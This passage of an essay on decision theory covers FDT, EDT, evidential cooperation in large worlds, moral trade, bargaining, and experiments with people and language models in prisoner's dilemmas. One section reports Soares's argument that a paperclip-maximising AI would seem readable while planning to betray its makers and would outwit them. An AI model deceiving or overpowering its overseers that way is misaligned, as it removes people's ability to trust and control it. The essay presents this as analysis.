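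A player who grows after watching her copy grow violates the same principle, since she knows she could have 10 and settles for 9. But copies that answer growth with growth face this choice every time they play, not only after an almost impossible error as in the bomb case, and they get 9 because they follow that rule. People can therefore reject FDT's advice about the bomb and still find growing attractive, although they then need a theory that separates the two cases.

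In *On Functional Decision Theory*, his published referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz explains why he thinks functional decision theory (FDT) is wrong. In one of his examples, you know that having children would make you miserable, but you believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably not exist. You would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT advises you to have children, even though you can see that you already exist. Defenders can reply that people who follow this advice are the ones who get to be born. To Schwarz, following it looks like giving up your happiness for an existence you already have.

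### Which prior should you use?

UDT requires you to judge policies by the probabilities you had before making any observations, but it doesn't specify which moment counts as the starting point, and that choice can change its advice. Suppose that at dawn you think you have an even chance of becoming the chooser in the one-sided pie game. By noon you have evidence that raises this to 90 percent, and by evening you know that you are the chooser. You should grow if you use your dawn probabilities, but you should take if you use your noon probabilities, because 90 percent is above the break-even point of 5/6.

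Going back to your earliest beliefs doesn't solve the problem. They may have been childish or confused, and you may never have held the beliefs the theory needs.

An updateless reasoner may also have to act on possibilities that she knows are false. Suppose her prior gives a 1 percent chance to a benefactor who pays 500 units to anyone disposed to take after seeing growth. The expected payment is 5 units, more than she gains by reciprocating. She would therefore plan to take, and would still take after learning for certain that there is no benefactor. To avoid such results, she needs a prior that gives little weight to strange possibilities, but UDT doesn't supply one.

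### How divided are philosophers?

Academic philosophers disagree about this, but decision theorists lean heavily towards CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, which is to take both boxes. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Overall, 39 percent favored taking both boxes and 31 percent favored taking one. Among the 48 decision theorists, the split was 73 to 21 percent, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

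The specialists have presumably thought longest about the arguments, so their opinion deserves some weight. But 48 people is a small group, and philosophers who already find causal reasoning convincing may be more likely to go into decision theory. The question was also about a predictor and two boxes, and some people who would take both boxes might still cooperate with a perfect copy, as Kment's theory allows.

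MacAskill contrasts the academic view with that of the rationality community, which is centered on the forum LessWrong and in which many people take FDT and its relatives very seriously. But FDT also has some standing in academic philosophy. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defended it in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals.

### Which theories survive?

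If you should grow with a perfect copy, then CDT and its updateless version are both wrong as general theories. If two selfish copies already exist and know which is which, neither advance contracts nor uncertainty about who they are will get them to cooperate. A causal theorist can consistently deny that you should grow with a copy, but then has to accept 5 units where a pair of less sophisticated players would get 9.

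EDT gives the right answer about the perfect copy. It is harder to say whether the visible copy and the copy with no choice count against it, since many people think taking is reasonable once you know that growing can't bring you anything. John's payment and the researcher's letter are better evidence against EDT, because in those cases it recommends paying for nothing.

Kment's combination of the two theories may appeal to people who want to grow with a deterministic copy but never accept a certain loss of one unit. Once you have seen the copy grow, its move is beyond your influence, so you compare 10 with 9 and take. But a program that knows it is deterministic would also follow EDT when it receives the researcher's letter, and would apparently pay.

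Updateless EDT grows in all the cases where FDT does, and it pays in neither of the two cases that count against ordinary EDT. It needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, not an account of what would happen if a mathematical fact were false. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only about problems, such as the smoking lesion, that some philosophers consider badly defined. But someone who adopts it still has to choose a prior and accept 9 units when she knows she could have 10.

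## Does the argument reach groups with different values?

Two selfish copies disagree only about which of them should get the units. Christiano meant his argument for real groups, which also disagree about what is worth having. He was writing about altruists who try to make people care more about animals, God, other people or their ancestors, hoping the change will last and affect how a future society uses its resources. He thought such plans were far-fetched, but his main objection was to their goal.

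In the pie game, a campaign like this is a way of taking. Suppose it persuades a tenth of all future people. Their resources will then serve your ends instead of the ones those people would otherwise have had, and the total will be no larger. You could have spent the same money on something that helps nearly every group's descendants, such as preventing a catastrophe. If campaigns work well enough, each group does better by campaigning whatever the others do, yet all of them would prefer that nobody campaigned and the money went into shared projects.

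### Are rival values really opposed?

Baumann doesn't accept this conclusion in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*. He reads Christiano as claiming that spreading values is often zero-sum, because other groups respond by spreading opposing values and nothing changes overall. Baumann answers that values are almost never exact opposites. He says nobody wants to minimize total welfare, and people who reject effective altruism would lose little if it gained members, particularly if the recruits would otherwise have been egoists.

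This is a good answer to the zero-sum claim, but a prisoner's dilemma can't be zero-sum. Suppose each group in the pie game counts a unit held by the other as a loss of *k* of its own units. Mutual growth is then worth 9 − 9*k* to each group and mutual taking 5 − 5*k*, so both groups prefer mutual growth as long as *k* is below 1. When *k* is exactly 1, both outcomes are worth zero to each group, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating. Christiano's argument therefore needs Baumann's observation that values are rarely opposite.

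Groups that consider each other harmful can still face a prisoner's dilemma. *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) gives the example of two clubs, for fans of the rival text editors Emacs and Vi, that both have booths at a fair. A club that helps with general organizing brings 10 new sign-ups to each side, while a club that works on its own booth brings 15 to itself. Each club counts a sign-up for its rival as half a loss. If both help with the organizing, each gets 20 sign-ups, worth 10 after the deduction. If both work on their booths, each gets 15, worth 7.5. If one works on its booth while the other helps, the outcome is worth 20 to the first club and −2.5 to the helper.

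Hostility makes cooperation harder to justify because it acts as a negative *K*. In the pie game, the threshold for the correlation *C* rises from 0.2 for groups that are indifferent to each other to about 0.64 when *K* is −0.5, and to 1 when their values are completely opposed. The argument therefore weakens gradually as hostility increases, and fails completely only when the opposition is total.

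Shared values have the opposite effect. If the other group will spend some of its units on things you like, those units are worth something to you. Once each is worth more than a fifth of one of your own, you should grow regardless of what the other group does. When two groups share many values, a campaign to convert one of them does less harm but also achieves less.

Some advocacy avoids this trade-off because it greatly advances the campaigners' goals while barely setting back anyone else's. Baumann mentions rules that require farms to stun animals before slaughter, which he thinks prevent a good deal of suffering, although most people care fairly little about farm animals. Campaigning for such a rule is closer to increasing the total benefit than to taking a larger share of it.

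Baumann's other main argument is that advocacy helps people reflect. He says part of it offers arguments for both sides and leads people towards what they would endorse on reflection, while part only promotes the advocate's own values. He thinks only the second part is a problem for cooperation. This seems right in principle, but the two are hard to separate in practice because most campaigners believe reflection would favor their values. Baumann himself says people often end up with the values they met first, or with those of someone they respect. A campaigner could check which part she is funding by asking whether she would still pay for the campaign if her opponents wrote half the material.

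Baumann also points out that a dilemma doesn't oblige anyone to cooperate, although he thinks cooperation is plausibly a good strategy here because the groups will meet again. In politics, groups usually promote their own priorities first and strike an explicit compromise later, for instance in a parliament. Baumann calls this robust but not ideal. This way, nobody has to guess what the others want. But if a group's influence in the parliament depends on how many people it has converted, every group has a reason to spend heavily on converting people before the compromise, which then comes too late to save that money.

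### Reasons that would survive without the decision theory

Someone who rejects the decision-theoretic argument may still have good reasons not to push their own values, and *Considerations for growing the pie* lists four.

- Altruists depend on the rest of the world to approve of their projects and help with them, and they lose this support if they try to distort the future's values at everyone else's expense.
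- Your choices may matter most if people's values would converge on reflection. In that case others would use resources much as you would, so it is more important to avoid disaster than to enlarge your faction's share.
- You may care directly about what other people would want after careful thought.
- You or your friends may use power badly. The post suggests thinking of your friends as well-meaning peers who may come to disagree with you, not as champions of the truth.

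Stein-Perlman compares these reasons by imagining that you seek power on behalf of a compromise between everyone's values instead of your own. He tentatively thinks this would remove all of the decision-theoretic reason, most of the reason to care about other people's considered values, and some of the worry about being wrong. It would not affect the argument from convergence, and it would do little to reduce the need for public support, because people who watch you gather power can't easily tell what you plan to do with it and may resist you either way.

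The test is useful because Christiano's conclusion about advocacy sounds sensible to many people who have never thought about copies, perhaps because of one of the other reasons. A causal theorist can accept all four of those reasons, and the third is kindness, the weight *K* from the earlier calculations.

### Moral trade

Groups with different values can cooperate more directly if they can talk to each other. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two coworkers, Rebecca and Christopher, who are each about to give $1,000 to a campaign, hers against gun control and his for it. An onlooker points out that the gifts will cancel out and that they both also like the charity Oxfam, so they agree to give it the whole $2,000. Each would rather give to their own campaign if the other's choice were fixed, but both prefer the joint donation to two gifts that cancel out.

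Suppose each of them thinks a dollar to Oxfam is worth 60 cents to their own campaign. The swap is then worth $1,200 to each. If Rebecca breaks the agreement and funds her campaign while Christopher gives to Oxfam, she gets $1,000 + $600 = $1,600, and he gets $600 − $1,000 = −$400. If both fund their campaigns, each gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma because they both value donations to Oxfam, even though they are completely opposed about guns.

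The swap can work even when the two sides aren't evenly matched. If Christopher planned to give $10,000, the two donors could each redirect $1,000 to Oxfam, and he could give his other $9,000 to his campaign. The swap also works if each donor believes their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two $1,000 campaign gifts together as worth $500 to their own side, so both should agree to the swap if they value a dollar to Oxfam at more than a quarter of a dollar to their campaign.

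Ord defines moral trade as trade that differences in moral views make possible. The parties needn't disagree about any single question. Victoria is a vegetarian for the animals' sake, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She starts giving 1 percent of her income to the same cause, and in return he stops eating meat, which he regards as a small sacrifice. Both think the arrangement makes the world better, even though Paul still believes animals don't matter morally.

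Few trades like this take place, mainly because the parties have trouble trusting each other. Each needs to know whether the other is keeping to the deal. Ord suggests that they could inspect each other's donation receipts, which turns a single game into a repeated one, or put money into escrow that they would forfeit by cheating. It is harder to know what would have happened without the deal. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria gained nothing from the trade. A public system for canceling donations would also tempt people to announce gifts they never intended to make. In 2012, a website called Repledge planned to match Democratic donations against Republican ones and send both to charity, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved legal questions. Thousands of people did post offers on websites that let Americans in different states swap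 votes in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections.

If Rebecca can't make an agreement, she has to rely on the evidential argument. Giving to Oxfam loses her $400 of value, and she gains $1,600 if Christopher does the same instead of funding his campaign, so she should give if *C* is above one quarter, which is a lot to expect with a coworker. Oesterheld, in his part of the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay, doubts that most people are similar enough for such reasoning to guide how they treat one another. For example, saving a stranger from drowning may not make it likelier that others would save you, because you may already know what people think about when they see someone drowning, and that it has nothing to do with your views on decision theory.

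### Cooperating with people you will never meet

Oesterheld nonetheless thinks the argument has large practical consequences, because the universe is probably much bigger than the part we can see. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) begins with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't communicate. Each can add either $2 to every other player's payoff or $5 to their own. Everyone gets $5 if all are selfish and $38 if all are generous. A generous player gives up $5 and gains up to $38 from the others, so generosity is the better choice under EDT when the average *C* exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13.

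He argues that beings in distant parts of the universe are in much the same position, if they care about what happens far away. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is very little left where you live. You can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 unit to you and to others who share your aim. Or you can do something worth 100 units to distant beings who also value other things, for instance by creating a happy society that makes art and does science. Somewhere else, a being who cares about art has filled her world with interesting things and neglected the suffering in it. She could relieve that suffering while giving up little of what she values. If she reasons as you do, your generosity is evidence that she will be generous too, even though neither of you can ever affect the other or learn what the other did.

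The idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. According to *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, it combines two views that seem to have little practical importance separately. Many people think the universe is vast but that most of it is beyond anyone's influence. Many also think they should cooperate with a near-copy of themselves, but they never expect to meet one. In a large enough universe there are probably many near-copies, and you don't have to meet them to cooperate with them. A causal decision theorist accepts that the universe is large but rejects the argument for cooperating with near-copies in it.

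ECL also differs from trade because the recipient need not be able to return the help. Oesterheld thinks you should benefit like-minded reasoners who can do nothing for you, because your choice may be evidence about others who can benefit you but whom you can't reach. He recommends promoting cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection on Earth, and ensuring that future superintelligent AI systems reason correctly about decision theory. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* concludes that ECL should push someone determined to spread one value system, or to gain power for impartial ends, to include more of the values that others hold across the universe.

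### When does a large universe favor cooperation?

Christiano worked out a condition for this kind of cooperation in his wormhole game, where a cooperator accepts a 1 percent risk of dying to spare the other player a 2 percent risk. It assumes that pairs of strangers play this game throughout a huge universe. For each player, *K* is the weight you give to that player's survival, and *C* is the correlation between your choice and theirs. You count as one of the players, with *K* and *C* both equal to 1. E[*C*] and E[*K*] are the averages over all players, and E[*CK*] is the average of their product.

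1. If you cooperate, you should expect the fraction of players who cooperate to be higher by E[*C*].
2. Each additional cooperator spares an opponent a 2 percent risk. These opponents are typical players, so the benefit, as you value it, is 2% × E[*C*]E[*K*].
3. Each additional cooperator also accepts a 1 percent risk. These are the players whose choices are linked to yours, and you may care about them more or less than about typical players. The cost, as you value it, is 1% × E[*CK*].

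You should therefore cooperate when

2 E[*C*]E[*K*] > E[*CK*].

If *C* and *K* are independent across players, E[*CK*] equals E[*C*]E[*K*], and the benefit is twice the cost, however small the averages are, as long as both are positive. In general, E[*CK*] is E[*C*]E[*K*] plus the covariance of *C* and *K*, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. The argument favors cooperating if the covariance is less than E[*C*]E[*K*].

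The condition fails badly in a small universe. Suppose there are 100 players, no other player's choice is linked to yours, and you care only about yourself. Then *C* and *K* are 1 for you and 0 for everyone else, so E[*C*], E[*K*] and E[*CK*] are all 0.01. The left side is 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002 and the right side is 0.01, so the loss is 50 times the gain.

Suppose every other player has a *K* of 0.3 and a *C* of 0.001. In an isolated game, the two together are far below the threshold of one half, so you should defect. With 100 other players you should still defect, because your own risk is a large part of the total you care about. With more than about 1,325 others, the condition holds and you should cooperate. Your choice is then evidence about enough people's choices that most of the expected risks and benefits fall on strangers. You care equally about the strangers who take the risk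 and the strangers they protect, and the protection is worth twice the risk.

Christiano concluded that the argument may give impartial people a strong reason to cooperate, even when their values are very different, but selfish people a much weaker one. By selfish people he meant those who care mostly about the future experiences of observers very like themselves. Suppose one player in a thousand is so like you that *C* and *K* are both 1, and you have no link to the others and don't care about them. By your values, cooperating then loses 500 times as much as it gains, and a larger universe doesn't help, because the people who lose are always the ones you care about. Someone who cares only about what happens to her personally has even less reason to be interested in the size of the universe. An impartial player also cares about many people who don't reason as she does, which keeps the covariance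 low.

The argument can apply to agents whose concern is impartial but not benevolent. For example, an AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible could have a reason to cooperate, provided it wants them in distant galaxies too.

### Do people who reason alike also want the same things?

The condition fails if the people whose choices are linked to yours mostly share your values, and there are good reasons to expect this. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Buhler argues that two people's decisions are most likely to be linked if they have a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, and that a common origin also shapes what people value. (He later said the essay didn't necessarily reflect his current views.) In his example, Alice plays a prisoner's dilemma after lunch. Her choice is much more likely to match what she would have chosen before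 lunch than what an alien with the same decision theory would choose. Similarly, two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related, although unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features.

Suppose 1 percent of players share your values and have a *K* of 1, while everyone else has a *K* of 0.1. In the wormhole game, you should cooperate only if the average *C* for people who share your values is less than about 15 times the average for everyone else. If you don't care about the others at all, the limit falls to about 2 times. The correlations can all be weak, because their overall strength cancels out. But a proponent of ECL has to show that correlations with people who have different values aren't much weaker than correlations with people who share yours, and nobody knows how to measure that.

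DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also thinks it plausible that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values, and doubts that ECL should change what people or early AI systems do. In an essay defending ECL, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a large enough universe may contain many beings who think about decision theory exactly as you do but want different things. That may well be true, but the same universe also contains many beings who think as you do and want what you want, so it doesn't settle the ratio between the two groups.

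Buhler adds that even if some of the linked beings have different values, Alice would have to know what those values are to help. He thinks they depend on so many small accidents that she would do better to pursue her original goals than to guess. This objection is weaker against general measures, because most beings with goals would probably like the future to have more resources and fewer wars, whatever those goals are. Christiano was also cautious about his own calculation, and thought there was a good chance that the basic picture was completely wrong.

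### Would an indifferent AI share with us?

Soares, who helped develop FDT, argues that some readers misunderstand theories like it when they hope that following one would lead a powerful AI system to leave people part of the universe. An agent that follows such a theory tries to get as much as possible of whatever it wants. It cooperates only when other players' actions depend on its doing so, not because it likes cooperating. It takes both of Newcomb's boxes if someone filled them without trying to predict its choice, and it defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

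The AI system in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* wants only paperclips, so it would have a reason to share with its makers only if their decision to release it depended on whether it would share. Suppose they would release it with probability *x* if it would later hand over half the universe, and with probability *y* if it would keep everything. Its expected share of the universe is *x*/2 if it would share and *y* if it would keep everything, so it does better by sharing only if *x* is more than twice *y*. A developer who barely understands the system and guesses that it has an even chance of sharing will release both kinds equally often, and the kind that keeps everything will get twice as much on average.

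Soares thinks that a system able to share would want to be easy to read, but that it would have an even stronger reason to look readable while planning to betray its makers. He also suspects that anyone who could tell the difference reliably would know enough about minds to build an AI system that shared their values in the first place. (He expects that a real system would simply outwit them before any of this mattered.)

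Commenters replied that his argument is much weaker when the share is very small. If the system gives up a fraction *s* of the universe, it gains by sharing when (1 − *s*)*x* exceeds *y*. For a share of one in a trillion, the makers need only be very slightly more likely to release a system that shares. One commenter agreed that decision theory gives us no claim to a large part of the universe, but thought a misaligned AI system was fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living people want. Even so, the commenter thought that hundreds of millions of people might die in a conflict first.

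Soares considered very small shares, such as a single star system, which is about one part in 10²⁴ of the resources within reach. For an AI to give up that share, there must be at least roughly a 1 in 10²⁴ chance that its makers' decision depended on what it would do. But a superintelligent AI could study its makers closely and conclude that the chance is lower than that, which would take only about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide.

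Another commenter suggested that if quantum mechanics produces many branches of history, people in a branch where things went well could make some paperclips in exchange for the survival of people in other branches. Soares doubted that the trade would be worthwhile. The survivors wouldn't know which of many possible AI systems to trade with, and he guessed that one large flourishing civilization is worth more than two of half the size. The commenter replied that a tiny fraction of the universe would provide almost everything they wanted, so giving up some of the rest would hardly matter. The dispute is now about whether anyone has something to offer and how much they would give up, rather than whether the AI system follows FDT.

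Soares's objection also applies to people. A group that already holds power can't expect to gain by sharing with a group whose past behavior didn't depend on whether the powerful group would share. The powerful group may still have other reasons to share, such as kindness, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), or the fact that it could have been the weaker group.

### Who gets how much?

Two copies in the pie game don't have to argue over how to divide the gains, because their positions are the same and the only natural division is 9 each. Other groups may agree that they should cooperate but disagree about what cooperating means. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay, you could just make the total as large as possible if bargains were completely reliable and people could transfer benefits freely. Anyone you helped could compensate you for what you gave up, and you could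 share the remaining gain. Most real dealings are less reliable, so a group that enlarges the total may never receive its share.

Even if a bargain is certain to hold, the groups could reasonably divide the gains in several ways. Suppose a strong group would end up with 8 units and a weak one with 2 if they didn't cooperate, but together they could have 18.

| Rule for dividing 18 units | Strong group | Weak group |
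|---|---|---|
| **Equal holdings** | 9 | 9 |
| **Equal gains over no cooperation** | 12 | 6 |
| **In proportion to what each would have had** | 14.4 | 3.6 |

Both groups prefer every row to having no deal. If each claims its favorite, their claims total 23.4 units and they may reach no agreement. Agreement is harder for groups that can't communicate, since each must guess which rule the other is using.

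The strong group has little reason to accept equal holdings, which would give it only 1 extra unit while the weak group got 7. *Cooperation Un-Veiled* considers what morality would look like if it followed such differences in power. If an employee has to wait around so that his boss never waits for him, the arrangement treats the boss's interests as at least seven times as important as the employee's. The essay calls it repugnant that such a morality would require the least of the rich, though it would still require them to give a great deal when a gift helps the poor a hundred times as much as it hurts the giver.

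Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats ECL as a bargaining problem in which the players are unsure of each other's values and circumstances. Oesterheld had proposed that everyone maximize a weighted sum of all the cooperators' values, with weights chosen to give each the same gains. This requires a common scale for values as different as art and the relief of suffering, and Treutlein argues against letting the choice of scale implicitly settle the bargain. He suggests that players might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome with the largest product of gains over what each would have without a deal. In the table, this is the middle row, where each group gains 4 units and the product is 16. The other rows give products of 7 and about 10.

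Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution can be a dependency equilibrium, in which each player's act has the highest expected value given what it indicates about the others' acts. Mutual growth between copies is an example of such an equilibrium, though it isn't a Nash equilibrium. Evidential reasoners could therefore settle on the Nash bargaining solution, but the result doesn't establish that they will.

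He also found that some cooperators can sometimes do better by leaving the compromise. Suppose three groups get nothing if they don't cooperate and can divide 12 units if they all do. Two of them, A and B, could get 10 units by cooperating without the third. The Nash bargaining solution gives each group 4, but A and B could leave and get 5 each. A pair of copies can't have this problem, because neither has anyone else to cooperate with.

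When neither side will join the other's project, a mixture of the two projects may help. Ord imagines two people who would achieve more by spending Sunday afternoon on the same project, although each thinks it slightly better to work alone on their own than to join the other's. If they had many Sundays, they could alternate. If they have only one, they could toss a coin to choose the project, or whoever gets the help could give money to the other's favorite charity.

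### Compromise and threats

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, examines how much people with different moral views could gain from such bargains in the long run. The gains could be enormous. Suppose most people want a pleasant society of a familiar kind and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted if the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had all the other galaxies within reach.

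Two groups can also share the same resources if they both value something those resources can create. People who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom might agree to create beings who have both. Suppose each group controls half of all resources, and each group values a unit spent on the shared good at a fraction *h* of a unit spent on its own ideal. Sharing is better for both groups when *h* is above one half.

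Forethought thinks such gains are unlikely between groups that value resources in proportion to their amount, wherever and whenever they are, and that have very specific ideals. For them *h* may be close to zero, and neither will accept a distant galaxy as a substitute for a nearby one. Groups with similar values can even have less to trade than groups with very different ones. Two people who value worshipping different gods can't worship both at once, but either might make a good trade with someone who cares about the environment. Groups like these have little reason to pool what they already hold, though they can still share an interest in increasing the total, for instance by preventing a disaster that would leave nothing for anyone.

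Threats could also cancel the gains from compromise. In one of the essay's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he probably thinks the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In the table above, if the strong group could credibly threaten to destroy the weak group's 2 units, the Nash bargaining solution would give the strong group 13 units instead of 12. Dividing gains according to what each side would have without a deal therefore rewards a group for making the alternative worse for the other side. Forethought also worries that a few people might hold all the power, leaving most views with no one to bargain for them, and that a majority might ban things it doesn't care about but others value highly.

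A group that always grows the pie, whatever others do, encourages them to take a larger share, as the comparison of programs showed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay advises helping other value systems when this takes few resources, but stopping if they take advantage. *Considerations for growing the pie* similarly accepts that it may be right to spend some resources on claiming your own share. It says that you have "a moral obligation not to be eaten", or at least not to be so easy to eat that you encourage people to try, and it recommends at least reciprocating when you can.

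Protecting a share is different from taking someone else's, and it can end the dilemma, as a free-software license can. Suppose a group in the pie game spends 1 unit on safeguards that reduce what the other group can take from 3 units to 1. Even a selfish rival will then grow. If the protected group grows too, it ends up with 8. Without protection, it would have ended up with 4 if it had grown and the other group had taken. If both groups do this, each gets 8.

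## How do people and AI models play these games?

Experiments can't settle whether you should grow the pie, because most players could be making a mistake. But they can help show which reasons players act on, since different reasons lead to different behavior. A kind player will grow the pie even after she has seen what the other player did. A player who treats her choice as evidence will grow it only while she doesn't know the other's choice, and more readily with someone like herself. A player who reasons from dominance will always take.

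### Knowing what the other player did

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested how knowing the other player's choice affects cooperation. Their subjects played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, sometimes with this knowledge and sometimes without it. When subjects knew the other player had defected, 3 percent cooperated. When they knew the other player had cooperated, 16 percent did, and when they didn't know the other player's choice, 37 percent did.

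Many subjects therefore competed when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle: if you would prefer an option knowing that an event happened, and also knowing that it didn't, you should prefer it when you don't know. The dominance argument for taking applies this principle to the other player's move.

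The pattern is what EDT recommends to someone who thinks her choice is good evidence about the other player's. Kindness doesn't explain it, because a kind player would also cooperate when she knew the other player's choice. A wish to return favors doesn't explain it either, because it should have had the most effect on people who had just seen the other player cooperate.

Shafir and Tversky had a less flattering explanation, which they set out more generally in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*. You may have a good reason to choose an option if an event happens and a different good reason if it doesn't, but no clear reason while you are uncertain. A player can compete to get the largest prize if she knows the other has cooperated, or to protect herself if she knows the other has competed. A player who doesn't know what the other did has to work through both cases to see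 that they favor the same choice, and people are often reluctant to do that. Shafir and Tversky thought Newcomb's problem showed the same failure.

More recently, cognitive scientists have modeled the subjects as making the best use of limited mental effort by estimating each option's value from a small sample of possible outcomes. This model also reproduces the pattern, and could explain why people with higher general intelligence tend to cooperate less in one-shot dilemmas.

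We can't tell from cooperation rates alone which explanation is right. A player who just hasn't thought through the two cases should stop cooperating once someone takes her through them, while an evidential reasoner would still cooperate. But these subjects were playing against strangers, for whom *C* is usually low, so even the evidential reasoners among them were probably overestimating it.

### Expecting others to choose as you do

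People seem to use themselves as evidence about others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes in which players could cooperate, defect or stay out of the game. Players who expected others to cooperate based this on their own tendency to cooperate, not on insight into the particular person they were facing. Those who intended to cooperate did better with the option to stay out than without it, while those who intended to defect generally did worse.

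For example, suppose either group in the pie game can call it off, in which case each gets 7. A grower who thinks 80 percent of others will grow expects 8 from playing, so she plays. A taker who thinks only 30 percent will grow expects 6.5, so he stays out. If half of all players are growers and they meet at random, a grower gets 9 when she meets another grower and 7 when she meets a taker, for an average of 8. Takers always get 7. The growers do better on average because the takers' low opinion of others keeps them from playing.

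This doesn't show that anyone cooperates *because* cooperating is evidence about the other player. Orbell and Dawes's players used their own inclinations to decide whether to play at all, and a causal reasoner can do that too. If you know you are inclined to cooperate, you can reasonably conclude that cooperation is common, decide to play, and then defect.

Hofstadter tried his argument for superrational cooperation on twenty friends in 1983. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied in pairings with each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one of the pair cooperated, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would have made $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Six cooperated and made $15 each, and fourteen defected and made $43 each. Anyone who cooperated because they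 expected the others to reason the same way was wrong about most of them.

### Fischer's similarity threshold

The psychologist Ilan Fischer developed a theory in which players don't have to be certain that others will match them. Under this theory, called subjective expected relative similarity, you judge how likely the other player is to make the same choice as you, and cooperate if that probability is high enough for the payoffs. Let *T* be the payoff to a lone defector, *R* the payoff to each of two cooperators, *P* the payoff to each of two defectors, and *S* the payoff to a lone cooperator. If you think the other player will match you with probability *s*, cooperating is worth *Rs* + *S*(1 − *s*) and defecting is worth *Ps* + *T*(1 − *s*). You should therefore cooperate when

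*s* > (*T* − *S*) / (*T* − *S* + *R* − *P*).

In the pie game this threshold is 6/10, the break-even match rate from Lewis's formula. In Hofstadter's game it is 5/7, or about 71 percent. Fischer intended the rule both as advice and as a description of what people do.

He tested the description on 215 undergraduates, using two sets of payoffs and leading the players to see their opponents as more or less similar to themselves. When the payoffs set the threshold at 0.63, cooperation rose from 33 percent with a less similar opponent to 59 percent with a more similar one. When the threshold was 0.8, it rose only from 25 to 34 percent. Players cooperated more when they saw the opponent as more similar and when the threshold was lower, as the theory predicts.

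People may also cooperate more with those who resemble them because they like them more, and this kindness would have more effect when cooperating meant giving up less. Jerry Burger and colleagues found in 2004 that people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday, though a shared birthday is hardly evidence of how a stranger makes decisions. Letting players see their opponent's move before choosing could separate the two explanations. Players should still cooperate more with a similar opponent if similarity works through kindness, but not if it works by making them expect that both will choose the same move.

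### Are two instances of a language model copies?

Language models make it much easier to study play between near-copies, because a company can run the same model thousands of times. Two instances with the same weights and prompt have the same probability of growing, but they can still give different answers because a model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated.

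*C* therefore depends on how much the model already knows about that shared probability, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, an August 2026 research note. If the model is certain that it always makes the same choice but doesn't know which, it can infer the other instance's choice from its own, and *C* is 1. If it has instead tested itself and knows that it grows exactly 90 percent of the time, its choice gives it no further evidence about what the other instance will do, and *C* is 0. In general, *C* is the variance of the model's estimate of the shared probability, divided by the variance of a single choice.

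Between these extremes, the model might consider every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. It should then think the other instance has a two-thirds chance of growing if the model grows, and a one-third chance if the model takes. *C* is therefore 1/3, which justifies growing in the pie game, where the threshold is 1/5. But in the game used in the note, cooperating means giving up 1 point to give the other instance 2, and the threshold is 1/2. There, a model can reason evidentially without any mistake and still defect against another instance of itself.

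### Telling models how similar the other player is

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models in a game where each was told how similar the other player was, as a score from 0 to 100 percent. If both players cooperated, they got 2 points each, and if both defected, they got 1 each. If only one defected, the defector got 3 points and the cooperator got none. When the prompt left out similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time.

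Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at a score of 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, usually because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 percent, where it did so 70 percent of the time, and went back to defecting at higher scores. GPT-4o wavered between cooperating and defecting throughout.

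The range from 60 to 80 percent makes sense because models that reason in the same general way can switch at different points, depending on how they interpret the score. Some took it as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. If that player makes the opposite choice the rest of the time, cooperating is better above 75 percent. More often, the models assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect. Defecting is then worth 1 point for certain, and cooperating is better above 50 percent.

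The models mostly justified cooperation by their own payoffs. A second AI model searched their written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification and found that maximizing one's own payoff was important at every score and for every model. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of cases, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Written reasoning may not reveal everything that produces an answer, but here it suggests that the models cooperated because they expected the other players' choices to correlate with their own, rather than out of kindness.

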